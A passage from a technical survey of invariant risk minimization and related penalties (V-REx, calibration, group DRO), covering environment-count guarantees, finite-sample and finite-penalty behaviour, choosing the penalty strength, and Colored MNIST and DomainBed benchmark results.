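A third training environment usually rules out this combination of spurious features, but not always. If the two features have means $Y$ and $Y$ there, their sum again has mean $2Y$. Each environment can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the constants multiplying $Y$ in the two means, which gives $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$. These points lie on one line, and whenever that happens, some combination of the features looks the same in all the environments. With three spurious features, the same is true of points on one plane. Any three points lie on a common plane, but a fourth lies off it unless it was deliberately placed there. Environments whose points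 don't all lie on one such line or plane are in *general position*. Blending data from two existing environments never helps, because the new point lies on the line between the old ones.

In the paper, the threshold is the number of spurious features. If there are at most that many environments, and the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, some linear predictor satisfies the IRM constraint, uses spurious features and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor. If there are more environments than spurious features, and certain technical conditions hold, every non-constant linear solution uses none of the spurious features.

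In an experiment with three invariant and six spurious features, the invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and all nine gave 99.8% when the spurious correlations stayed the same at test time. When the experimenters reversed those correlations at test time, IRM usually failed as badly as ERM if it had trained on six or fewer environments, but did much better with more than six. The experimenters had to tune $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully, because training otherwise often collapsed to the ERM solution.

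### When the noise differs too

The threshold is one environment too low if the variance of the spurious features also changes. For a linear score with Gaussian noise and equally common labels, the log-odds are the score times

$$2 \times \frac{\text{mean of the score when } Y = 1}{\text{variance of the score given } Y}.$$

The IRM constraint requires the ratio of a score's mean (as a multiple of $Y$) to its variance to be the same in every environment. Suppose there is one invariant feature $Z_c$, with mean $Y$ and variance 1, and one spurious feature $Z_e$, with mean $Y$ and variance 1 in the first environment and mean $4Y$ and variance 6 in the second. The ratio for the score $Z_c + 0.5Z_e$ is $1.5/1.25 = 1.2$ in the first environment and $3/2.5 = 1.2$ in the second. This score satisfies the constraint and is more accurate than $Z_c$ alone in both environments, even though there are more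 environments than spurious features.

The theorem's technical conditions exclude this example, but one of them can never hold when there is exactly one more environment than spurious features. Wald and colleagues prove that two more environments than spurious features are enough for calibration in the same model. They remark that calibration therefore needs one more environment than IRM, but the example suggests that IRM needs the extra environment too. V-REx would penalize this score because it is more accurate in the second environment.

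### The guarantees side by side

The original guarantee for IRM covers numerical labels. It assumes that $Y$ is a linear function of some hidden stable variables plus independent noise, and that the model sees $d$ inputs that mix these variables linearly with spurious ones. If a representation of rank $r$ (one that extracts $r$ independent combinations of the inputs) satisfies the IRM constraint in more than

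$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

environments in general position, it satisfies it in all environments. General position here means that, at any wrong predictor, the gradients of the risks in the different environments point in more than $d - r$ independent directions.

With ten inputs, the formula requires more than 19 environments at rank 1 and more than 7 at rank 5. A higher rank lowers the count because the classifier has as many weights as the rank and has to satisfy one equation per weight in each environment. At rank 10, two environments would be enough, but a representation that keeps all ten inputs can satisfy the constraint only if none of them is correlated with the noise in the label.

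*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* objects that nothing in the IRM objective controls the rank. This matters for IRMv1 because its penalty checks only one equation per environment, so a zero penalty guarantees only a representation of rank 1. For rank 1, the formula gives $2d - 1$.

For V-REx, the linear theorem of Krueger and colleagues, with its three interventions on each input, requires 30 environments.

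Wald and colleagues prove two results about calibration for linear models with Gaussian data. In the first, the labels are binary and the spurious features can have any covariances, which may change between environments. Calibration then forces the weights on the spurious features to zero if there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features.

The second concerns numerical labels, with $d_c$ causal inputs and $d_{sp}$ spurious ones. Calibration of both mean and variance recovers the causal weights if there are more than $\max(d_c + 2,\, d_{sp})$ environments. Calibration of the mean alone needs more than $d_c + d_{sp} + 1$. The proof for the mean alone does not use the assumption of equal label noise, so the extra environments provide some tolerance for noise shifts. Both versions require the average inputs and labels to differ between environments, so neither covers the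 linear chain, where every variable has mean zero.

The following table gives the smallest number of environments that each theorem accepts for ten inputs, five of them stable and five spurious:

| Guarantee | Environments | What the environments may change |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, representation of rank 1 | 20 | Distribution of the inputs, including their correlation with the label noise |
| IRM, representation of rank 5 | 8 | The same |
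| V-REx | 30 | One input at a time, forced to a fixed value |
| Calibration, yes/no label | 11 | Means and covariances of the spurious features |
| Calibration of mean and variance, numerical label | 8 | Distribution of the causal inputs, and how the label affects the spurious ones |
| Calibration of the mean only, numerical label | 12 | The same |

These numbers can't be used to rank the penalties, because the theorems make different assumptions and most of the counts are higher than necessary. In the yes/no case, calibration gives one equation per environment. The unknowns are the five spurious weights and one constant, so seven environments are enough to rule out every spurious solution for almost every choice of means. Counting equations and unknowns in the same way gives 11 environments instead of 20 for IRM at rank 1.

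The linear chain fits this pattern. It has two inputs, so the formula requires four environments at rank 1, and counting equations gives a minimum of three. Two were enough only because of how the noise levels changed together.

Even the lower counts can't be met for photographs, which can easily have hundreds of spurious features. If one of the four styles in PACS is held out for testing, the other three could rule out at most two spurious features under the linear threshold. The partial invariance of Choraria and colleagues makes the count harder to meet, because each group of environments has to meet it separately.

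### Flexible models and distant environments

In the linear setting, each new environment removes some of the remaining solutions. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that this reasoning does not hold when the model can be any function. The proof constructs a predictor that behaves like the invariant rule near the training data and like ERM everywhere else.

Suppose there are 100 spurious features with unit variance. An example's squared distance from the mean of its environment and label is then a sum of 100 terms that average 1, so nearly every example lies about 10 units from that mean. Draw a ball of radius 14.1 around each mean. The predictor works as follows:

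- If the spurious features fall inside one of the balls, it ignores them and uses only the invariant features.
- If they fall outside all the balls, it uses every feature, with the weights that ERM would choose.

By the paper's bound, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside the balls. In a test environment whose means lie 15 units from the center of every ball, examples typically lie $\sqrt{15^2 + 100} \approx 18$ units from those centers, so nearly all of them get the ERM prediction. The predictor is then wrong more than 97% of the time if the spurious correlations are reversed strongly enough in the test environment and the ERM weights worked reasonably well in every training environment.

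Let $p$ be the fraction of training examples outside the balls. The IRMv1 penalty of this predictor is proportional to $p^2$, because only those examples contribute to the gradient. If the loss is the error rate, the risks differ between environments by at most $p$, so the V-REx penalty is at most $p^2/4$.

The same construction works against calibration penalties. The invariant rule is perfectly calibrated, and the constructed predictor differs from it on a fraction $p$ of the examples. Each of those examples can change its own term in the weighted average error inside MMCE by at most 2, so MMCE is at most $2p$ and its square at most $4p^2$. For $p$ equal to four in a million, the squared MMCE is less than $10^{-10}$ per environment. If the noise were bounded and no training example fell outside the balls, the two predictors would be identical on the training data, so any penalty computed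 from that data would have the same value for both.

This result shows that the objectives permit such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network would barely reduce its training loss by learning the balls, because they matter for so few examples. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the model memorize them. The result still rules out a general guarantee for flexible models in environments far from the training data. Such a guarantee needs either training environments that cover the relevant range or assumptions about how the environments are related.

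### When invariance carries over

Kamath and colleagues study assumptions of the second kind. They describe a family of environments by a parameter, such as $\beta_e$ in the two-bit problem, and ask when invariance at the training values implies invariance at all values.

In the two-bit problem, any two distinct environments are enough. An invariant predictor may give the same output to a group of inputs only if the group's average label does not depend on $\beta_e$. Of the 15 nonempty groups that the four possible inputs form, five meet this condition, and every way of dividing the inputs among those five gives either the shape rule or a constant prediction. Each of the other ten groups has a different average label at any two values of $\beta_e$, so two environments rule them all out.

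The result extends to any family with finitely many inputs and labels in which the probabilities are *analytic* functions of the parameter. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, is determined everywhere by its values on any small interval. In these families, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the truly invariant predictors. For the scalar test that IRMv1 uses, the proof requires infinitely many training environments that fill a region of positive volume. The proof also requires such a set of environments for true invariance when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

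The claim "almost any two" applies to exact probabilities. A spurious predictor can still come so close to passing that a finite sample may not reveal that it fails.

Without analyticity, even infinitely many environments may not be enough. In a counterexample from the same paper, a parameter $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1. As $\theta$ rises to $1/4$, shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while color's disagreement rate rises from 0 to 30%. After that, color stays at 30% and shape's rate climbs from 10% toward 100%. Shape is therefore equally reliable in every training environment below $1/4$, but a rule based on shape is almost always wrong near $\theta = 1$. The path is continuous with a sharp corner at $1/4$, but a smooth, non-analytic path could fail in the same way.

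All three penalties accept the shape rule in those training environments, because the rule is calibrated and has equal risks there. Deciding whether hospitals or countries resemble the analytic family or the one with the corner requires knowledge about them that the training data cannot provide.

### Choosing among invariant predictors

Even when the training environments identify every invariant predictor, the one with the lowest training loss can be a poor choice. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to $-1$, $0$ or $1$, and a label of $-1$ or $1$. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$, so each input alone gives an invariant predictor. Their joint relationship with the label varies across environments, so no invariant predictor uses both.

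The environments also differ in how often $X_2$ is zero, which happens with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. A zero carries no information about the label. With half-squared loss, the risks are

$$R_\theta(0.3X_1) = 0.47, \qquad R_\theta(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM returns $0.3X_2$. As $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, that predictor's risk rises to 0.5, no better than always predicting zero, while the risk of $0.3X_1$ stays at 0.47.

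Calibration does not help to choose between $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$, because both are calibrated in every environment. V-REx can help, since only $0.3X_1$ has the same risk in every environment. But with training environments at $\theta = -0.1$ and $-0.15$, the risks of $0.3X_2$ are 0.461 and 0.4565, which are so close that $0.3X_1$ has the lower V-REx objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 4,400.

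An alternative is to require the joint distribution of predictions and labels to be the same in every environment, which would select $0.3X_1$ here. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict in general, because no predictor can satisfy it when the overall frequency of the labels differs between environments.

### Diversity and the cost of searching

The theorems so far count environments, but two environments can be different enough to satisfy a theorem and still be nearly alike. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how far apart environments are by a number $\gamma$, the typical size of the largest shift in a spurious feature's mean once the invariant features are known. They consider linear models with $d$ inputs, in which a $k$-dimensional part of the input is invariant. When the label induces the shifts, reliable recovery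 begins at roughly

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d - k)}{m\,\gamma^2}$$

examples per environment, where $m$ is the number of environments. Doubling $\gamma$ divides the data requirement by four. Doubling $m$ halves the requirement per environment, which leaves the total unchanged. Splitting the same data into more environments therefore gains nothing by itself.

Diversity cannot entirely replace having enough environments, though, because the result assumes that the shifts between environments cover every spurious direction. With $m$ environments there are at most $m - 1$ independent shifts, so covering all $d - k$ spurious directions takes at least $d - k + 1$ environments, which is again the linear threshold.

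Zhou and colleagues also argue that, even with enough diverse data, finding the invariant features can take too much computation in practice. They start from a problem in which the label depends only on one hidden combination of a few of the many inputs, and they assume that no fast algorithm can find this combination. They then add one spurious feature whose relationship with the label differs between environments. An exhaustive search recovers the invariant direction from a moderate amount of data, but it takes exponential time. Any fast method that recovered it would also solve the original problem. Two environments are enough for this construction, and adding more does not make the search easier.

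The result depends on the hardness assumption, which Zhou and colleagues motivate by analogy with well-studied problems but do not derive from them. It is also less specific to invariance than it sounds, because the hidden combination would be just as hard to find with data from a single environment and no spurious feature.

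## How the penalties behave at finite strength and on finite data

Most of the guarantees so far concern predictors whose penalty is exactly zero when computed from exact probabilities. A real training run has a finite $\lambda$, a limited sample and a starting point, and all three affect which predictor it produces.

### How strongly each penalty acts on one feature

Wang, He and Cui study finite penalties in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* by taking one feature at a time. Let the prediction be $\beta X$, and let $c_e = \mathbb{E}_e[XY]$ and $q_e = \mathbb{E}_e[X^2]$. With half-squared loss, the risk is $R_e(0) - c_e\beta + \frac{1}{2}q_e\beta^2$. With a bar for an average over environments, the IRMv1 penalty factors into

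$$\beta^2 \cdot \overline{(c_e - q_e\beta)^2}.$$

If a model that outputs zero has the same loss in every environment, the V-REx penalty factors in a similar way:

$$\beta^2 \cdot \operatorname{Var}\left(c_e - \tfrac{1}{2}q_e\beta\right).$$

Near $\beta = 0$ the terms with $q_e$ drop out, so the coefficient of $\beta^2$ is the mean of $c_e^2$ for IRMv1 and the variance of $c_e$ for V-REx. The first depends on how large the feature's correlation with the label is, and the second on how much that correlation varies. In the Colored MNIST version of the two-bit problem, where $q_e = 1$, the coefficients of $\beta^2$ are:

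| Feature | $c_e$ in the two environments | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Color | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

V-REx does not affect the shape feature, but it acts so weakly on the color feature that it needs a large $\lambda$. IRMv1 suppresses both features, and it suppresses color only twice as strongly as shape. At small weights, IRMv1 mostly penalizes features for being predictive.

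The assumption of equal starting losses holds here because the label is always $+1$ or $-1$. It fails in the linear chain, where V-REx gains a term proportional to $\beta$ that causes the initial push toward $X_2$.

### Shrinking a feature and eliminating it

Consider a model whose only input is the color. Wang and colleagues average the risks over environments instead of adding them. With two environments, this halves the $\lambda$ that V-REx needs and leaves the $\lambda$ of IRMv1 unchanged. All values of $\lambda$ below follow their convention. The weight with the lowest objective is:

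| $\lambda$ | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |

The V-REx weight is $0.7/(1 + 0.02\lambda)$, which shrinks smoothly as $\lambda$ grows and never reaches zero. The IRMv1 weight barely changes until $\lambda$ is about 50, then jumps from 0.69 to 0.015. It jumps because the IRMv1 penalty, $\beta^2[(\beta - 0.7)^2 + 0.01]$, is small both near 0.7 and near zero.

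Group DRO has no penalty to strengthen. It gives more weight to the environment with the higher loss, here the one with $c_e = 0.6$, so it never lowers the color's weight below 0.6.

These results agree with the general predictions of Wang and colleagues, who expect V-REx to reduce reliance on a shortcut continuously, IRMv1 to follow irregular paths with sharp drops at large $\lambda$, and group DRO to level off while still relying on the shortcut somewhat.

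Other penalties remove a feature completely at a finite $\lambda$. The paper explains the difference with a two-layer model in which $\beta = w\theta$ and ordinary weight decay of strength $\mu$ acts on both factors. Suppose one penalty, of strength $\lambda_1$, acts on $w^2$ and another, of strength $\lambda_2$, acts on $(w\theta)^2$. If $\gamma$ measures the feature's sensitivity to the environment, and $c$ and $q$ are positive averages over environments, the final weight is

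$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\left(0,\; c - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_1\gamma)}\right)}{q + \lambda_2\gamma}.$$

In one of the paper's settings, $c = 0.5$, $q = 2.25$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, the weight without either penalty is 0.133. Setting $\lambda_1 = 1.05$ makes it exactly zero, whereas $\lambda_2 = 1.05$ lowers it only to 0.091, and even $\lambda_2 = 100$ leaves 0.003. When $w$ and $\theta$ are both small, the benefit of using the feature is proportional to $w\theta$. A penalty on $w^2$ is of the same order and can outweigh it, but a penalty on $(w\theta)^2$ becomes negligible by comparison and so never removes the feature completely.

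IRMv1 and V-REx act on $(w\theta)^2$. Some penalties eliminate features, including those that match the average internal features across environments. Matching averages is stricter than requiring invariance because it also penalizes a stable feature whose average differs between environments.

The standard-deviation penalty of Xie and colleagues also eliminates features, although it compares only risks across environments. For the color-only model, the penalty equals $0.1\beta$, so the best weight is $0.7 - 0.1\lambda$, which reaches zero at $\lambda = 7$.

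### The hump between zero and the good solution

For a model that uses only the shape, the IRMv1 penalty is $\beta^2(\beta - 0.5)^2$. It is zero at the constant rule ($\beta = 0$) and at the correct weight ($\beta = 0.5$), and rises between them, as in the one-weight version of the linear chain. Up to $\lambda = 16$, the ordinary loss is strong enough to move the model past this rise. Beyond that, the penalized loss has a second minimum near zero. At $\lambda = 100$ this minimum is at $\beta = 0.01$, and gradient descent in small steps from any weight between zero and 0.24 ends there.

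V-REx has no such hump, because a shape-only predictor has equal risks at every weight.

CLOvE, which the paper does not analyze, pushes small weights in the opposite direction. A model with a small positive weight on the shape is right 75% of the time but has a confidence of only $(1+\beta)/2$, so it is underconfident. Its squared MMCE, $(0.5 - \beta)^2/4$, falls steadily as $\beta$ rises to 0.5. Computing the penalty on probabilities instead removes CLOvE's blind spot but brings back the hump, because the errors at high and low predictions then have opposite signs and nearly cancel when the predictions are close together. With the kernel of Wald and colleagues, this penalty is roughly $0.3\,\beta^2(\beta - 0.5)^2$, about 0.3 times the IRMv1 penalty.

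When both inputs are available, an IRMv1 model can partly avoid the hump by giving the color a small negative weight. The trap near zero then exists only when $\lambda$ is above roughly 100, but IRMv1 experiments often use 10,000 or more.

The ERM solution, $0.29X_1 + 0.60X_2$, is a much better starting point than zero. The derivatives in the two environments cancel there and along a curve that leads to the shape rule, $0.5X_1$. On this curve, a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has a penalty of $[0.1\,b(1-a)]^2$, which keeps falling until the curve reaches the shape rule. This supports switching the penalty on only after some ordinary training. Waiting too long is also risky, because the penalties can detect little in a network that has memorized its training data.

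### A test on images

Wang and colleagues tested their predictions on handwritten digits with a bright marker in one corner. The label indicates whether the digit is below five, with 25% of the labels flipped. The marker's correlation with the label ranges from 0.66 to 0.74 across four training environments and is −0.70 at test time. The variance of this correlation across the training environments is 0.0009, less than a tenth of the variance of the color's correlation in the two-bit problem.

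They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Because of the flipped labels, a perfect digit recognizer reaches only 0.75 at test time. In one version, all four environments contain the same digits with the same labels flipped. In the other, each environment has its own digits, matched for appearance and label noise. The results, averaged over five runs, were:

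| Digits | Training | Response to marker, relative to ERM | AUC for recognizing the digit | AUC with misleading marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | V-REx, λ = 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx, λ = 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |

With identical digits, V-REx removed almost all reliance on the marker with little loss of performance. With different digits, it removed most of that reliance, but test performance was barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty had also shrunk the differences between the digits' scores, so a small remaining response to the marker could still change their ranking. The version with different digits also had only a quarter as many examples per environment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the digits.

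IRMv1 damaged digit recognition earlier in the scan when the digits were identical. Group DRO still relied heavily on the marker when the digits differed, which fits the predicted plateau.

The design favors V-REx more than an ordinary data set would. Each training step used matched batches of 128 examples per environment, with identical digits and flips. A model that ignores the marker therefore has exactly the same loss in every batch, so chance differences don't add to its V-REx penalty. Independent batches of that size would differ by chance in how well the digit predicts the label. In the two-bit setting with four environments, such differences would give the shape a V-REx coefficient of about 0.0044, five times the marker's true coefficient of 0.0009.

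### Finite samples and exact invariance

Even when training uses the whole sample at every step, chance differences between environments make stable features look slightly unstable. In the two-bit problem, V-REx should not penalize the shape, but with 256 examples in each of two environments, the expected penalty coefficient is 0.0015. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, this alone would reduce the weight of a shape-only model from 0.5 to about 0.13. With 8,192 examples, the coefficient is 0.00005 and the weight falls only to about 0.46.

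Wang and colleagues compared samples of 256 and 8,192 examples on artificial data and found that the penalties harmed stable features earlier with the smaller sample. For one method that matches feature averages, they traced the damage to sampling. At $\lambda = 100$, its unwanted penalty on the stable feature had a strength of 2.86 with 256 examples and 0.05 with 8,192. Ordinary weight decay had a strength of 0.2.

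An infinite $\lambda$ makes the problem much worse. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the color 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The exact IRMv1 constraint recovers the shape rule. They then altered the probabilities slightly, as sampling would:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape disagrees with label | 24.5% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
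| Color disagrees with label | 10.5% | 19.5% | 30.2% |

Only the predictor that always outputs zero now satisfies the constraint. At small $\lambda$, the penalized solutions are nearly the same as before, but at some point as $\lambda$ increases, they drop abruptly to zero.

The collapse occurs because the three environments impose three equations on an odd predictor, which has only two weights. With exact probabilities, the shape rule satisfies all three equations because the shape is equally reliable in every environment. After the small changes, no nonzero pair of weights satisfies all three. With two environments, there would usually still be a solution close to the shape rule. Adding environments helps to rule out spurious features, but it also makes exact invariance harder to achieve on a sample.

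For odd predictors under half-squared loss, the collapse comes at a $\lambda$ of roughly 10,000. Just before it, the best predictor is still about $0.48X_1 - 0.02X_2$, so the solution gives no sign that the collapse is close. With about 7,500 examples, the estimate of the shape's reliability is typically off by half a percentage point. The squared violation is inversely proportional to the sample size, so the largest safe $\lambda$ grows linearly with the sample. This is consistent with Kamath and colleagues, who suggest that $\lambda$ should rise at a suitable rate as the sample grows.

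The other penalties respond more gently to the same changes. Under V-REx, the weight of a shape-only model shrinks gradually, reaching half its original value at a $\lambda$ of about 7,400. Under CLOvE, the best positive weight moves only from 0.5 to 0.499, however large $\lambda$ is. The constant predictor still has a lower CLOvE penalty, but a model shrinking toward it would first become underconfident and incur a much larger penalty.

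Kamath and colleagues also suggest relaxing the full IRM constraint so that a classifier only has to come within some tolerance of the best one in each environment. How to implement this in practice is an open problem.

### What each penalty needs from a batch

V-REx takes the least computation of the three because it needs only the average loss in each environment, which ordinary training already calculates. Xie and colleagues point out that a penalty of this kind involves no gradient and no inner maximization. IRMv1 needs a derivative in each environment, and training then has to differentiate that derivative. MMCE compares all pairs of examples in a batch, which makes 16,384 pairs for 128 examples and about a million for 1,024. Each pair involves only two confidences and two correctness values, so the comparisons usually take little computation relative to running a large network.

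The penalties differ more seriously in how they respond to sampling noise. The following table compares the color rule $0.7X_2$, which should have a penalty, with the shape rule $0.5X_1$, which should have none. Each of the two environments has 128 independent examples, and the IRMv1 and CLOvE penalties are averages over the environments.

| Penalty | True value, color rule | Expected value from noise alone, shape rule |
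|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, squared on one batch | 0.0049 | 0.0015 |
| V-REx | 0.0049 | 0.0007 |
| CLOvE | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

CLOvE has the weakest signal relative to noise in this example. For IRMv1 and V-REx, the noise also gives an advantage to the constant zero predictor, because its derivative and loss do not vary from example to example.

All three penalties can be estimated without bias. IRMv1 uses a two-batch product, and the counterpart for V-REx with two environments multiplies the gap between the risks in one pair of batches by the gap in another pair. For MMCE, leaving out the pairs that match an example with itself and dividing by the number of remaining pairs is enough.

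Splitting each batch of 128 into two halves removes the bias from the IRMv1 penalty estimate but not the noise. For the shape rule, the product of the two halves' gradients averages zero, but its standard deviation is 0.0029 in each environment, more than half of the color rule's true penalty.

### Choosing λ without test data

Practitioners usually choose a setting by comparing accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In the Colored MNIST version of the two-bit problem, this selects the color rule. Holding out a whole environment does not help, because color predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. As Wald and colleagues note, accuracy in new environments often conflicts with accuracy in familiar ones, so this selection method can cancel the benefit of the penalty.

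The training objective is also an unreliable guide for choosing a network. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks with random settings for each method on the original Colored MNIST problem, using squared loss. IRMv1 generally had a much lower test loss than ERM, but the IRMv1 network with the lowest penalized training loss, at $\lambda = 10^6$, did notably worse at test time than always predicting zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had avoided this problem by using test data to help select their network. Kamath and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no principled method for choosing $\lambda$ was known. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026), which proposes a different invariance penalty, still leaves its $\lambda$ to "some model selection criteria".

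The choice of $\lambda$ matters most for IRMv1. When Xie and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 on the PACS images, average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points with IRM and by less than 3 with V-REx. The same $\lambda$ does not give different penalties equal strength, but a practitioner who searches over powers of ten has more room for error with V-REx. Xie and colleagues also propose a formula for setting $\lambda$ without test data, but it applies only to their standard-deviation penalty and makes that penalty too weak for the two-bit problem.

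Wald and colleagues suggest setting a threshold for validation accuracy and, among the models that exceed it, selecting the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the training environments. They trained 300 models on Colored MNIST, 100 each with ERM, IRM and CLOvE, and measured average ECE and the IRMv1 penalty on held-out data from the training environments. Accuracy in the new environment had a correlation of −0.92 with average ECE and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty, so average ECE was the better indicator of robustness.

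Part of this gap may arise because the IRMv1 penalty is squared. The correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow a straight line, so a few very large penalty values can lower the correlation even if the penalty ranks the models well. The result also comes from a single artificial problem with balanced labels, where ECE's failure to distinguish a 70% prediction from a 30% one does little harm.

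A minimum accuracy is necessary because a constant model can be perfectly calibrated, but the threshold is hard to set. On Colored MNIST it must be below 75%, although models that use color reach about 85% on average. Someone who didn't know how much accuracy came from color could easily set the threshold at 80% and exclude every model that relies on shape alone.

The validation sets also have to be large enough. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a nonzero ECE on a finite sample. If such a model always has a confidence of 75%, its expected ECE is about 0.05 with 50 examples per environment, which equals the true ECE of the color rule, and about 0.01 with 1,000 examples.

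## Do the penalties beat ordinary training on test benchmarks?

Sceptics argue that none of these penalties reliably beats ERM when every method gets the same network, the same amount of tuning and no access to test data. The best evidence for this view is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 neural networks and found that no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. Both had co-authored the original IRM paper a year earlier, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

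A penalty adds at least one setting, $\lambda$, and usually a second for when to switch it on. If researchers choose these by looking at test accuracy and tune ERM less, the comparison partly measures how much they tuned each method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method without a rule for choosing its settings as incomplete.

### One set of rules for every method

DomainBed, the software they wrote for the comparison, runs nine methods on seven image collections. It hides one environment at a time for testing and trains on the others. Every method gets twenty random combinations of settings for each hidden environment, and one of three rules picks the winner:

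1. **Training-environment validation.** Hold back 20% of the data from each training environment, pool it, and pick the network with the highest accuracy on the pool.
2. **Leave-one-environment-out.** Train repeatedly with one training environment missing, measure accuracy on the missing one, and retrain the best settings on all of them.
3. **Test-environment validation.** Pick the network with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test environment.

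The third rule is an "oracle" that is unavailable in practice. DomainBed allows it only one evaluation per combination of settings, with no early stopping, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmarking method. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, including the choice of settings, so their error bars include random variation from both the search for settings and training.

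The average accuracies over the seven collections were:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test-environment validation | 68.9% | 69.2% |

Two outliers skew these averages. Under the first rule, most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, a collection of about 587,000 images in six styles, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. Without DomainNet, the gap is 0.2 points. Under the oracle rule, IRM's small lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six collections, IRM averages 1.8 points below ERM, even though this rule uses test data to choose $\lambda$.

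The choice of network and training recipe mattered far more than the choice of penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list an earlier published result of 71.1% for REx on PACS. Under DomainBed's rules, with a larger network (ResNet-50) and random cropping, flipping and recoloring of the training images, V-REx later reached 85.8% and ERM reached 85.7%.

### Colored MNIST with and without the test set

The penalties look best on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues flip 25% of the labels and color each digit to match the resulting label. They then swap the color of 20% of the digits in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. At test time, a perfect digit recognizer therefore scores 75%, and a classifier that predicts from color as it learned to in training scores 10%.

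*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives these accuracies:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| Network trained on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% ± 0.4 |

The gradient-norm and variance-of-risk penalties both recover most of the accuracy of a color-blind network, and the gap between them is within the noise. But the settings were tuned on the test set. Krueger and colleagues reused Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM settings and changed only the penalty.

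Under DomainBed's first rule the advantage vanishes. ERM scores 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. The figure of 52% is itself misleading, because it averages over three tests of very different kinds. For ERM and IRM, the separate results are:

| Color agrees with label in the test environment | In the training environments | ERM, rule 1 | IRM, rule 1 | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
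| 90% | 80% and 10% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 10% | 90% and 80% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

In the first two rows, the color is associated with opposite labels in different training environments. When the environments are pooled, the color agrees with the label 45% or 50% of the time, so it is nearly useless and ERM learns the shape without a penalty. Only the last row tests the problem the penalties are meant to solve, and there both methods score the same as a rule that uses only the color.

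The oracle columns show that the problem lies in model selection. DomainBed draws IRM's $\lambda$ evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100,000, so on average only about three of the twenty draws exceed 10,000, the range that the original experiments used. Even so, oracle selection among those twenty yielded a network with 65.2% accuracy, against 30.0% for ERM, so the search did produce networks that mostly ignore the color. They were not chosen under selection by training-environment accuracy because following the color gives about 85% on the pooled validation data.

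Selecting models by their accuracy on a left-out training environment works no better. When the color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, a network trained only on the first learns to follow the color and scores 10% on the second. A network trained only on the second learns the opposite rule and scores 20% on the first. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so this selection method favors it. That probably explains why IRM drops from over 70% to 49.3% and 49.5% in the two easy tests, and ERM to 46.0% and 46.6%.

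One selection rule needs no test data to find a network that relies on digit shape. Wald and colleagues recalibrated each of their Colored MNIST networks, then chose the one with the lowest average calibration error among those above an accuracy threshold. Selecting by validation accuracy alone gave a network with 85.4% accuracy in the training environments and 11.0% in the test environment. With the threshold set just below 75%, their rule gave 65.0% in the test environment, about the same as DomainBed's oracle. The sceptics ask for this kind of selection rule, although the threshold is difficult to set.

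In the same experiments, both IRMv1 and CLOvE produced networks close to the best invariant one on standard Colored MNIST. IRMv1 did so more often, which Wald and colleagues attribute to search ranges they had not adjusted for CLOvE.

They also reversed the roles of the two features. The color was now the stable feature and agreed with the label 95% of the time, while the digit agreed 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% at test time. At $\lambda = 10^6$, the CLOvE network with the lowest training objective had close to the best invariant test loss. The corresponding IRMv1 network had a loss close to that of the false solution Kamath and colleagues had predicted.

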